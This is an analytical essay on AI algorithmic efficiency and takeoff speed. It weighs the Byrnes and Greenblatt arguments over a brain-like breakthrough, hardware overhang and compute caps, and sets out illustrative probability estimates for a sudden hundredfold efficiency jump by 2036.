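A single efficiency figure can combine many different changes, as the falling cost of training a model like GPT-2 shows. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later wrote a small open training program called nanochat. A model trained with nanochat for three hours on eight H100 GPUs, at a cost of $73, matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by half about every nine months.

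The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 224, and the price of a chip-hour from $8 to about $3. But an H100 is also much faster than the older chip, so the 224x combines better hardware with better training. Byrnes guesses at the following split:

6 (cheaper computation) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better text) = 600

Only the 5x and the 8x reduce the number of operations. Together they multiply to 40x, or about 69 per cent a year, while the learning method alone improved by about 26 per cent a year. The hardware figure has some support, because Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar grows by about 30 per cent a year, or 6x over seven years. The other three factors are guesses he chose to fit the total.

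The change in training text plausibly accounts for a large share of the gain. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from educational pages, which suit a comparison that tests knowledge and reasoning. Researchers could measure this share instead of guessing by training both designs on both collections of text and counting the operations each combination needs to reach GPT-2's score.

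### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years after GPT-2. At a higher rate, such as 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's training methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms are not very different. Both are transformers that learn by predicting text.

Some of DeepSeek-V3's changes save training compute. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 specialised experts, of which each token uses eight, so only about 3.5 per cent of the experts are active for any token. A new balancing method spreads tokens evenly among the specialised experts. The model is also trained to predict several tokens ahead, which gives it more to learn from each passage.

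Other changes make better use of hardware. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its record of earlier tokens so that longer texts fit in a chip's memory. This can make the model cheaper to train and run without reducing the number of operations by as much. DeepSeek also rearranged about a tenth of the training text so that the model had to fill in a missing middle section.

The high estimates from the studies above are 7x for mixture-of-experts, 4x for dividing compute better between model size and text, 1.3x for modern components and 10x for better text. Multiplying them gives a generous total of 364x, or about 2.7x a year. The estimates are not measurements of DeepSeek-V3, and the gains may overlap, as they did in the ablations. The total also leaves out predicting several tokens ahead and everything done after the main training run, but these omitted changes would have to add another factor of nearly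 3,000 to bring it to a million. A rate near 3x a year fits this pair of models much better than 10x.

### How large a jump the transformer was

The disagreement about rates also affects whether the transformer counts as a jump. At 3x a year, a gain of 77x equals four years of ordinary progress, well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts treats as rare. But Ho and colleagues' 3x rate already includes the transformer's growing advantage. If everything else improved by only 30 per cent a year, as Byrnes thinks, the same gain equals almost 17 years of progress, and the transformer would count as a large discontinuity.

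Hernandez and Brown provide some independent support for a gain of this size. They found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. But that comparison covers three years of progress, and the 77x is relative to a kind of LSTM that was available in 2012, so the transformer's gain over the best alternative in 2017 was probably smaller. The rate before 2017 is also uncertain, because Ho and colleagues had few models from those years. If the transformer's gain was only their 7x, it was equal to about seven and a half years of progress at 30 per cent a year, rather than almost 17.

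The brain-like breakthrough that some forecasters expect would have to be larger than any of these estimates for 2017. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM passed 1,000x only at about the amount of compute developers were using in 2023, which was several thousand times more than in 2017. By then, developers had also corrected the Kaplan rule.

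## How quickly a breakthrough would take effect

The transformer reached its full advantage only as developers' budgets grew, and a brain-like method could start slowly too. For the gain to come in one large step, as the fourth premise requires, researchers must get the method working well soon after they discover it, on chips that already exist.

### Byrnes's case for a sharp change

Byrnes expects a brain-like breakthrough to take effect quickly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once the new kind of AI does something impressive that language models can't do, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to become superintelligent. Superintelligent here means that it figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. At the low end, a single training run could pass both milestones within a week. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*,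 a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence after millions of person-years of research.

Before the first milestone, Byrnes thinks the method will be much like probabilistic programming today, a small field that most people ignore, with a few niche uses. He expects most of the difficulty to come at this stage. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. He thinks anything that could stop such a system from surpassing people would already have stopped it from matching them. Once it matched them, developers could improve it in fairly simple ways, such as adding neurons, running it faster or merging what several copies had learned.

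Low compute would also make experiments cheap. At the price quoted earlier, Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP for training a human-level system would cost about $13,000, so $1 million would pay for 75 full training runs. He expects each run to take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, ten H100s would take about two months and forty would take two weeks, so his figures are roughly consistent. His claim that one gaming card could do the training in "many months" fits less well. An RTX 4090 can reach about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit arithmetic, twice the figure quoted earlier, and even at that speed it would need nearly four years.

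In his last argument, Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name an ingredient that takes years to get right but that early versions don't need in order to be impressive. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written about the brain.

### The case for gradual progress

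Paul Christiano set out the general case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubled in a single year.

His reasoning is partly economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train a weaker one. He also thinks it has been uncommon for a technology to depend on one secret ingredient, and that AI applications have depended relatively little on single insights.

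In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in results, so an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the final system's ability. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor's almost self-sustaining predecessor existed only an hour earlier, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

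The reactor shows how this can happen. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. With 1.001, it grows 22,000-fold. The reactor has this threshold at 1 because its output feeds back into the reaction, but ordinary training has no such feedback. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, no single component even doubled a transformer's efficiency. A learning rule could still behave more like the reactor if it barely worked until one essential part was in place.

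Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what chimpanzees show, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no technology. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can produce a large jump in ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so their progress should be steadier. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise to superintelligence, about a one-in-three chance.

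### Greenblatt's objections and Byrnes's replies

In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt applies the case for gradual progress to a brain-like method. He suggests that efficiency itself is an ingredient of the kind Byrnes couldn't identify. The first version to match top human experts might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human uses in a lifetime, and he expects researchers to take a while to reduce the requirement to the brain's level.

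Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly. He claims they won't do anything language models can't already do until the method is nearly finished, so few people will use or notice them.

Greenblatt also argues that a simple idea can take years to develop, as the language model did. Byrnes answers in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the popular account, in which language models advanced through many small improvements, is somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he thinks the improvements come from these models' reliance on large amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like method wouldn't share. In Gundlach and colleagues' test, later refinements to the transformer gave a combined gain of only about 1.3x. This partly supports Byrnes, since it suggests that the original design already contained most of what mattered.

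Greenblatt's third objection is that compute drives progress. He estimates that AlphaZero's skill rose by two to four standard deviations among human Go players for every tenfold increase in compute. On his reckoning, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where it matches top humans. The climb he describes in Go is about 5.5 standard deviations, so at that rate it would take

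10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000 times more compute.

Byrnes replies that today's compute curves are irrelevant to a very different algorithm. He also claims that going beyond human level might take little new research but many more chips, which could be true even if Greenblatt is right about compute. If it is true, the speed of the change depends on how many chips are already available. Greenblatt concedes that developers could scale up quickly if the data centres built for language models were still there.

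Finally, Greenblatt expects developers to combine an early brain-like method with language models, which would let it add to existing trends instead of breaking them. Byrnes thinks the combination would be no better than a language model alone until the core of the method worked. He compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played quite well but belonged to a different line of development. Greenblatt points out that this comparison works against Byrnes, because it implies that language models will do a good deal of human work first and that the new method will then overtake people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but it is hard to reconcile with a breakthrough by a small group using a few chips.

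### What an unfinished method could do

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree because they see different flaws in an unfinished version of the method. Greenblatt thinks it is mainly inefficient, which a developer with enough chips can make up for, while Byrnes thinks it lacks something essential, so extra chips won't help.

If Greenblatt is right, the largest developers will get there first. Suppose a company has 1,000 times as many chips as a small laboratory. It can reach the same result while the method is still 1,000 times less efficient, so its lead over the laboratory is

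lead in years = log 1,000 / log (yearly improvement in the new method).

If researchers make the method ten times more compute-efficient each year, the company is three years ahead, and powerful systems that need a lot of compute appear long before ones that need little. Greenblatt expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If Byrnes is right, the company's chips give it almost no lead.

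Greenblatt's and Byrnes's timelines overlap. Greenblatt expects the whole transition to take roughly six months to a few years, while Byrnes's range is zero to two years. A thousandfold gain spread over two years would be about 32x a year. That is between MIRI's estimates of 16x and 60x a year for catching up with older language models, although those rates are very uncertain. So the upper end of Byrnes's range may not require unprecedented progress.

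### Sparse and sequential methods on GPUs

All of this assumes that the method runs well on existing chips. A method that needs fewer operations saves less time than expected if the chip performs those operations slowly:

practical gain = reduction in operations × (new method's FLOP/s / old method's FLOP/s)

A transformer in training might run at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a chip rated at 10¹⁵. It can do this because each weight the chip fetches from memory is used for a large number of tokens at once. Now suppose that a brain-like method learns from one experience at a time, adjusting its weights after each. The chip then uses a weight for only one multiplication and one addition before it has to fetch the next. By Cannell's figure of about 10¹² memory operations a second, this comes to 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the method needs 1,000 times fewer operations, the practical gain is

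1,000 × (2 × 10¹²) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 5.

The chip would lose most of the breakthrough's efficiency gains while waiting for data. Sparse connections could make this worse, because the chip would have to fetch weights from scattered places in memory.

Learning in sequence also takes time. To fit twenty years of experience into two weeks, a system would have to learn about 520 times faster than a person. Byrnes expects systems to learn at least 100 times faster than people, because they would run faster, gather experience in parallel and avoid various human inefficiencies.

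Parallel copies could solve both problems. If 500 copies of the system had different experiences at the same time, the chip could use each weight 500 times per fetch, which would bring it close to full speed. But developers would have to merge what the copies learned. With backpropagation, they can do this by averaging the adjustments from many examples. Nobody knows whether the cortex's learning rule would allow merging, and people can't merge their memories. Byrnes's forecast of two-week training runs depends heavily on the untested assumption that merging would work.

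A commenter on his essay doubts that one or two GPUs could ever be enough, because the brain relies on a huge number of long-distance connections. The commenter cites an estimate that matching the brain's internal communication would take 5,000 modern GPUs. This is very weak evidence, because the estimate came from OpenAI's o3 model and the commenter hadn't checked it. Even if it were correct, 5,000 GPUs would be fewer than a frontier training run uses.

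If a brain-like method fit GPUs poorly, the length of the delay would depend on whether programmers could fix the problem. They have already adapted one kind of sparsity to GPUs in mixture-of-experts models, which do dense arithmetic within each active expert. A similar solution for a brain-like method might take months. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives some reason to expect a good fit. It argues that general AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, for which developers already have suitable chips.

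If the method needed new chips, the delay would be longer. If designing and manufacturing them took three years, the installed GPUs would be little use for the new method during that time, and the gain would then spread only as fast as factories could produce replacements. The delay would probably still be shorter than in Sara Hooker's example of deep learning, which lacked suitable hardware for about thirty years. Few people were willing to pay for AI chips in the 1980s, whereas a proven thousandfold gain today would attract enormous investment.

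### The hardware overhang

If the method does suit GPUs, developers can use it without building anything first, because they have already installed a very large stock of chips for language models. Installed chips that a more efficient method could use at once are called a hardware overhang.

Take a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a gain of 1,000,

5 × 10²⁶ / 1,000 = 5 × 10²³ FLOP

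would produce an equally capable model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, that is about 14,500 chip-days, or 145 H100s running for 100 days. The old method would need 145,000 of them. At the price quoted earlier, the cost falls from about $330 million to $330,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. Byrnes expects his version of the method to need even less and thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how.

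In the same 100 days, the owner of 145,000 chips could train a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the old method, provided that the new method was still 1,000 times as efficient at that scale and the owner had enough suitable data. Without the breakthrough, developers would need five years to reach that level if budgets grew fourfold a year, or nearly three if efficiency also improved by the ordinary 3x a year. If the method were public, small groups would reach today's frontier while the largest developers moved well beyond it.

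A small group that kept the method secret could still go past today's frontier by renting chips. With $33 million, it could match an old-method training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's. Secrecy could also delay the breakthrough's effects. Byrnes thinks a group with a long lead might use some of that time for safety testing, but he expects this to add months at best.

The overhang grows while the method remains undiscovered. Developers install more chips every year, and if the gain increases with scale, the method would also get more out of each chip. If the gain grew with compute as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, and compute budgets quadrupled every year, the gain available at the frontier would rise by about 58 per cent a year. Discovering the method ten years later would then bring a gain almost 100 times larger.

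### Compute thresholds and caps

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Forethought, MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. After a thousandfold gain in compute efficiency, training a model equal to Grok 4 would take 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a twentieth of the EU's threshold and half of MIRI's proposed cap.

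Ordinary progress would also bring a model that now needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP under each limit, but more slowly than a breakthrough would. The table shows how long ordinary progress would take.

| Fall in compute needed | Under 10²⁵ FLOP | Under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year (Byrnes, core learning method) | 15 years | 24 years |
| 3x a year (the rate in MIRI's proposal) | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
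| 20x a year (MIRI's estimate for catching up) | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000x at once | Immediately | Immediately |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, regulators have time to see the problem coming and lower the compute limit. After a sudden gain, they would have to lower it sharply and at once. A limit low enough to cover 5 × 10²³ FLOP would also cover many harmless models trained with the old methods, such as the earlier example with eight billion weights and 16 trillion tokens, which takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would also find it much harder to track groups of 145 chips than large data centres.

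Forethought argues that caps may hold better than the 3x rate implies, because so much past progress depended on growing compute. It cites a version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction that runs from 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute budgets, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient, or about 3.5x a year. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, or 1.9x a year, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. A cap that stops budgets from growing may also slow algorithmic progress. That would weaken the case for also banning AI research, as MIRI proposes to do.

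The same reasoning counts against a plan in *AI 2040*, a policy proposal that Forethought discusses, to let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that if the transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current training scales, which researchers would almost certainly notice.

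The 155x figure doesn't carry over directly to a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a million times higher than 10¹⁸. Developers under that cap could keep all the gains transformers already provide at 10²⁴ FLOP, and they could find any new method whose advantage appears below it. The cap would block only methods whose advantage first appears in larger runs. Forethought also warns that the past may be a poor guide, since each new level of compute could make different algorithms worthwhile.

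For a brain-like method, the scale at which the gain appears matters more than whether the gain grows with scale. The brain's lifetime compute is right at MIRI's cap by Carlsmith's central estimate and well below it by Byrnes's figure. If the first three premises hold and chips can do the brain's work with about as many operations as the brain, human-level training fits under the cap even if the gain depends strongly on scale. The cap would still help if Cannell is right that GPUs would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or if early versions were as inefficient as Greenblatt expects. It would also keep large developers from using their chips to go far beyond human level in one training run.

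Scale dependence might make the method harder to recognise in small experiments. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, in which case a researcher could find the method in a rat-sized network and then enlarge it. A rat has about 200 million neurons, one five-hundredth as many as a human. Scaling down Carlsmith's central estimate by that factor gives about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 10²⁰ FLOP over a two-year life. That would cost less than $100 to run, and no practical cap on compute would prevent it. But rats can't write or do mathematics, so a working copy of a rat's learning method might score badly on every test that AI researchers now use.

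## Estimating the chance of a sudden jump

Here, a sudden jump means that a new method cuts the compute needed to match existing AI at least 100-fold, at budgets developers already have, within two years of first outperforming existing methods. Ordinary progress of 3x a year would give only 9x in that time. Defensible starting points give probabilities from below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent for such a jump by 2036.

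### How often other technologies jump

One starting point is how often technologies of any kind jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosive power and the strength of chess programs. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was.

The group calls a jump large if it equals at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that met both conditions, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. At least one such jump occurred in 32 per cent of the trends.

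That share is too high for technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected likely examples from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, then chose measures that might show those examples as jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its result as a loose upper bound.

One forecaster tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. By the forecaster's own quick judgement, 19 had a discontinuity, and in 12 it was big. Assuming that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. The assumption has some support, because AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that the forecaster thought plausibly had big jumps, and had found large, robust ones in three. But the stricter test may leave out real jumps where the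 records are poor. For instance, it excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

### From a share of technologies to a yearly rate

The 32 and 8 per cent figures cover the whole history of each trend, sometimes centuries, so neither is the chance of a jump in the next ten years. AI Impacts found an average of 0.37 large, robust jumps per trend, but only about 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, the chance in any given decade is about 1 per cent.

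The forecaster reached a similar rate by another route. Among technologies with a big jump, and leaving out printing, the first one came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. That suggests about a 1 per cent chance per year for a technology that has a jump at all. If about 10 per cent of technologies have one, the rate for a technology picked at random is

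0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

For AI, the forecaster raised the chance of ever having such a jump to 30 per cent, and the yearly chance, if AI is going to have one, to 2 per cent. Together these give about a 5.5 per cent chance of a jump within ten years. The forecaster admitted that the adjustment wasn't principled, and made it partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump. Commenters disputed this because GPT-3 continued a known scaling law with a larger budget.

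These rates can't be applied directly to compute efficiency, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress and AI improves unusually fast. At 3x a year, a century of progress would be a gain of about 5 × 10⁴⁷-fold. A hundredfold gain equals only 4.2 years of progress, less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. Jumps of four years must be more common than jumps of a century, so 1 per cent per decade could be far too low.

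However, most of the ten events improved on the previous best by only a modest multiple. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the best liners. These jumps equalled centuries of earlier progress only because that progress had been so slow. Of the events for which Grace gives before-and-after figures, only nuclear weapons brought more than a hundredfold improvement, raising the energy released per unit of weight from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times.

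AI Impacts gives a reason to expect smoother progress in cost than in technical performance. If an improvement is worth a great deal, people will pay nearly that much for an early, expensive version, so value for money rises less abruptly. Even nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Compute efficiency is close to a measure of cost, so it too could rise less abruptly with a brain-like method if large developers were willing to use the method while it was still inefficient, as Greenblatt expects.

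The transatlantic flight fits Byrnes's expectations better. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could fly far enough. A brain-like method might likewise improve for years without affecting any measure that AI developers watch, then pass some threshold, such as being able to use language. Grace notes that people following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Someone following progress in brain-like AI specifically might have similar warning.

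Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, progress could be faster after a hundredfold gain than before it, and that gain alone would understate the breakthrough's effect.

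### A rate from deep learning itself

The track record of technology in general may be a poor guide to a field with so much money and talent, so another approach uses only the record of deep learning since AlexNet in 2012. The calculation below illustrates this approach and is not a published forecast.

Assume that jumps occur independently at a constant average rate, which we don't know. The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate, and its effect here is to add half an event to the number observed. After n jumps in 14 years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten is

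1 − (14 / 24)^(n + ½).

With no earlier jump, this comes to 24 per cent. With one, it comes to 55 per cent.

The transformer is the only serious candidate. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77x at 2017 budgets, while Ho and colleagues estimated 7x. Both are below 100x, although the first is close enough that a small error in the fitted curves could hide a gain of that size. With a threshold of 50x, the transformer would count under the first estimate but not the second. More than half of the 55 per cent therefore depends on how we classify this one event.

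The estimate also depends on which historical record is used. The table shows the same calculation with a longer record, and with the assumption that only half of all jumps would be brain-like.

| Assumption | No earlier jump | One earlier jump |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years of history | 24% | 55% |
| 70 years, back to early neural networks | 6% | 18% |
| 14 years, but only half of jumps are brain-like | 14% | 37% |

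The last row matters because the argument from the brain is about only one source of jumps. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says that even if the successor to language models is very different from them, it is less than 50% likely to be brain-like.

The figures in the first column are also weak because, with no events to count, they come almost entirely from the half event in the prior. The formula would give the same 24 per cent chance to a sudden millionfold gain, since nobody has found one of those since 2012 either. It is reasonable to treat 24 per cent as a sign that 14 years without a jump can't rule one out, but it is weak evidence that one is likely.

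### Multiplying the four premises

Base rates don't include any of this argument's claims about brains. To include them, we can estimate the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply these probabilities. The values below are again illustrative. The first column is for readers who find Byrnes mostly convincing, and the second is for those who don't.

| Premise | Sympathetic | Sceptical |
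|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain learns with at least 100 times less compute than a transformer of equal ability would need | 80% | 40% |
| 2. Most of this comes from how it learns | 80% | 50% |
| 3. By 2036, researchers find the method and it runs well on existing chips | 30% | 5% |
| 4. At least a hundredfold gain arrives within two years | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 12% | 0.2% |

Cannell's estimates, which leave hardly any gap between the brain and GPT-4, could support scepticism about the first premise. Zador's case for innate wiring is a reason to give the second no more than even odds. For the third, the sympathetic value is based on about a one-in-three chance of discovery and a small risk that the method suits GPUs badly, while the sceptical value is based on a one-in-ten chance of discovery and even odds that the method suits GPUs badly. On the fourth, the sympathetic reader expects an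 unfinished method to do little until its last essential part is in place, while the sceptic expects it to be useful but inefficient.

The two answers differ by a factor of almost 60. The third premise accounts for a factor of 6, the fourth for a factor of 3, and the first two together for a factor of 3.2. Better estimates of the brain's computation would therefore settle less of the disagreement than better evidence about how soon researchers will find the method and how it will behave before it is finished.

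#### Premises that stand or fall together

The probabilities have to be conditional because the premises are related. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the cortex uses one simple learning rule. If it does, let premises 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 90, 50 and 70 per cent. If it doesn't, let them have 50, 10 and 10 per cent. The chance that all three hold is

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7) + 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 9.8%.

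Someone who judged each premise separately would get 62, 22 and 28 per cent. Multiplying these figures would be a mistake, because the result, 3.8 per cent, is less than half the probability of a jump that the same beliefs imply.

One premise can also be true for a reason that makes another less likely. If the brain needs few operations because its connections are sparse, the first premise holds but the third becomes less likely, because GPUs run sparse networks inefficiently.

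#### Too many steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also produce a low answer simply because the argument has many steps. If each of ten steps is 80 per cent likely, the conclusion is only 11 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be 60 per cent likely, each step would have to be about 95 per cent likely, and people seldom give such high figures to claims they have just been asked to doubt.

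The result of a long chain of probabilities can depend heavily on a single contestable input. One forecast of whether AI would do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043 gave a 60 per cent chance to inventing the algorithms, 40 per cent to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, and 16 per cent to running costs falling far enough. Multiplying these three alone brings the chance below 4 per cent. The 16 per cent figure relied on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

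A chain also covers only one route to a sudden jump. Researchers might find a hundredfold gain unrelated to the brain, just as they found backpropagation without copying neurons. If other routes had an independent 5 per cent chance, the total would rise from 12 to about 16 per cent for the sympathetic reader. For the sceptic, it would rise from 0.2 to about 5 per cent, and nearly all of that would come from the other routes.

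### What could change the rate

The calculation from deep learning's history assumed a constant rate. This is plausible only if growth in research effort roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

*Cheaper experiments* should raise the rate. At the prices quoted earlier, $1 million buys five training runs at the scale of a human lifetime, and in five years it might buy 33. The commenter who gave those prices argues that if human-level AI becomes possible at around that scale, someone is likely to find it in the next ten years. Another commenter asks why the right scale should be one lifetime instead of something closer to evolution. Halfway between a lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) and evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP) on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10³² FLOP, or about 600,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Budgets that quadrupled every year would take almost ten years to grow that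 much. The first commenter agrees that both possibilities deserve some weight, but gives less to the evolutionary scale because natural selection is so inefficient.

*More researchers and money* should also raise the chance of a jump, if they go to the right work. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that fields usually attract more researchers as their ideas get harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has attracted researchers faster than this pattern would predict. Suppose that ideas get no harder to find, that research effort grows by 10 per cent a year, and that the chance of a jump depends on effort rather than time. The next ten years would then contain more than twice the effort of the last fourteen, and the chance of a jump would rise from 24 per cent to 44 per cent.

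But most of the new money goes to language models. Alexander himself thinks leading companies won't risk another approach while scaling still works. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has blamed OpenAI for setting back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, because frontier research is no longer published and language models draw attention away from other ideas. If he is right, total spending on AI is a poor guide to how many people are looking for a brain-like method, and a slowdown in language models might help the search more than another increase in funding.

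A long search without success is evidence against a sudden jump. If ten more years pass without one, the same formula gives a 16 per cent chance for the following decade, down from 24. The estimate falls gradually because the formula treats every year alike. It should fall faster for someone who, like Byrnes, thinks cheap hardware is already good enough.

### AI systems as researchers

The largest possible change to the rate would come from AI systems that do AI research. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it. It suggests the loop could fit three to five years of algorithmic progress into less than one year, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to start such a loop.

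At 3x a year, efficiency would improve 27x to 243x in three to five years. The upper part of that range exceeds the hundredfold threshold without any insight into the brain. Such a gain would come from many ordinary improvements arriving quickly, so it would have the effect the argument predicts, but it would not be evidence for the argument. If efficiency were already improving 100-fold a year, a brain-like discovery that brought another hundredfold gain would equal only one year of progress.

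In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast debate on whether human-level AI could build runaway superintelligence by 2032, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, says he has long been sceptical of such an acceleration. It would mean about six years of progress, as much as from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos, within a year of AI reaching human level. He expects limits on computing power and on data from human experts to hold AI back, and he thinks such data underlies most recent progress.

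To illustrate the compute bottleneck, suppose research output depends equally on the number of researchers, R, and the computing power for their experiments, C, so that output is proportional to √(R × C). A hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would then produce only ten times as much. The true relationship is unknown, and better researchers might waste fewer experiments.

Patel's bottlenecks matter less for a brain-like method than for language models. A compute budget the size of Grok 4's would cover about 1,700 runs at the scale of a human lifetime, and a method that learns from its own experience wouldn't need large amounts of expert data. The harder problem is knowing which ideas to test and recognising a promising result when the early versions perform badly. An AI system that works by improving benchmark scores might discard the right method because its early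 versions score badly, as people have done.

Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch, rather than become independent researchers. Someone who expects them to become independent researchers would have reason to estimate a higher chance of discovery.

### Published forecasts

One of the most sceptical reviews came from AI Impacts in around 2018. It called the base rate of sudden jumps in technology "extremely low", and none of the arguments it examined convinced the group that AI was more likely to jump than other technologies. It had then verified only about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. By 2020 it had found ten robust jumps worth over a century and many smaller ones, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The later count weakens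 the group's claim about the base rate, but not its replies to the arguments about AI. The group also found no jump of more than ten years in either of the AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition.

Byrnes said in June 2025 that the next paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He thinks it could come as early as 2030 because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for data centres to be built or engineers to be trained. He doubts it will come sooner, given the state of current research, but doesn't rule it out. If we spread his range evenly over 2030 to 2050, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 30 per cent. He also expects the change to be sharp, so nearly all of that 30 per cent is the chance of a sudden jump.

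A commenter on his essay puts the chance of human-level AI over the next decade at about 20 per cent if progress in language models stalls. The same commenter had said that cheaper computation and greater investment alone shouldn't take anyone above about 25 per cent. These figures are too high to use as forecasts of a brain-like jump, because they apply only if language models stall and they cover human-level AI by any method, whether it arrives suddenly or not. If half of the 20 per cent came from brain-like methods, and a fifth of those arrived suddenly, the chance of a brain-like jump would be 2 per cent, given a stall.

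Alexander's forecast comes from the spacing of past discoveries. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that importance in about nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five. The rule behind these numbers is

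chance within t years = 1 − T / (T + t),

where T is the time since the last such advance. Over ten years, it gives 53 per cent for an advance like the transformer and 38 per cent for one like deep learning. This is nearly the same calculation as the one with the Jeffreys prior, and the first result is close to 55 per cent for the same reason, namely that it counts the transformer as the kind of event in question. The list of landmarks is also short, and Alexander chose it with hindsight.

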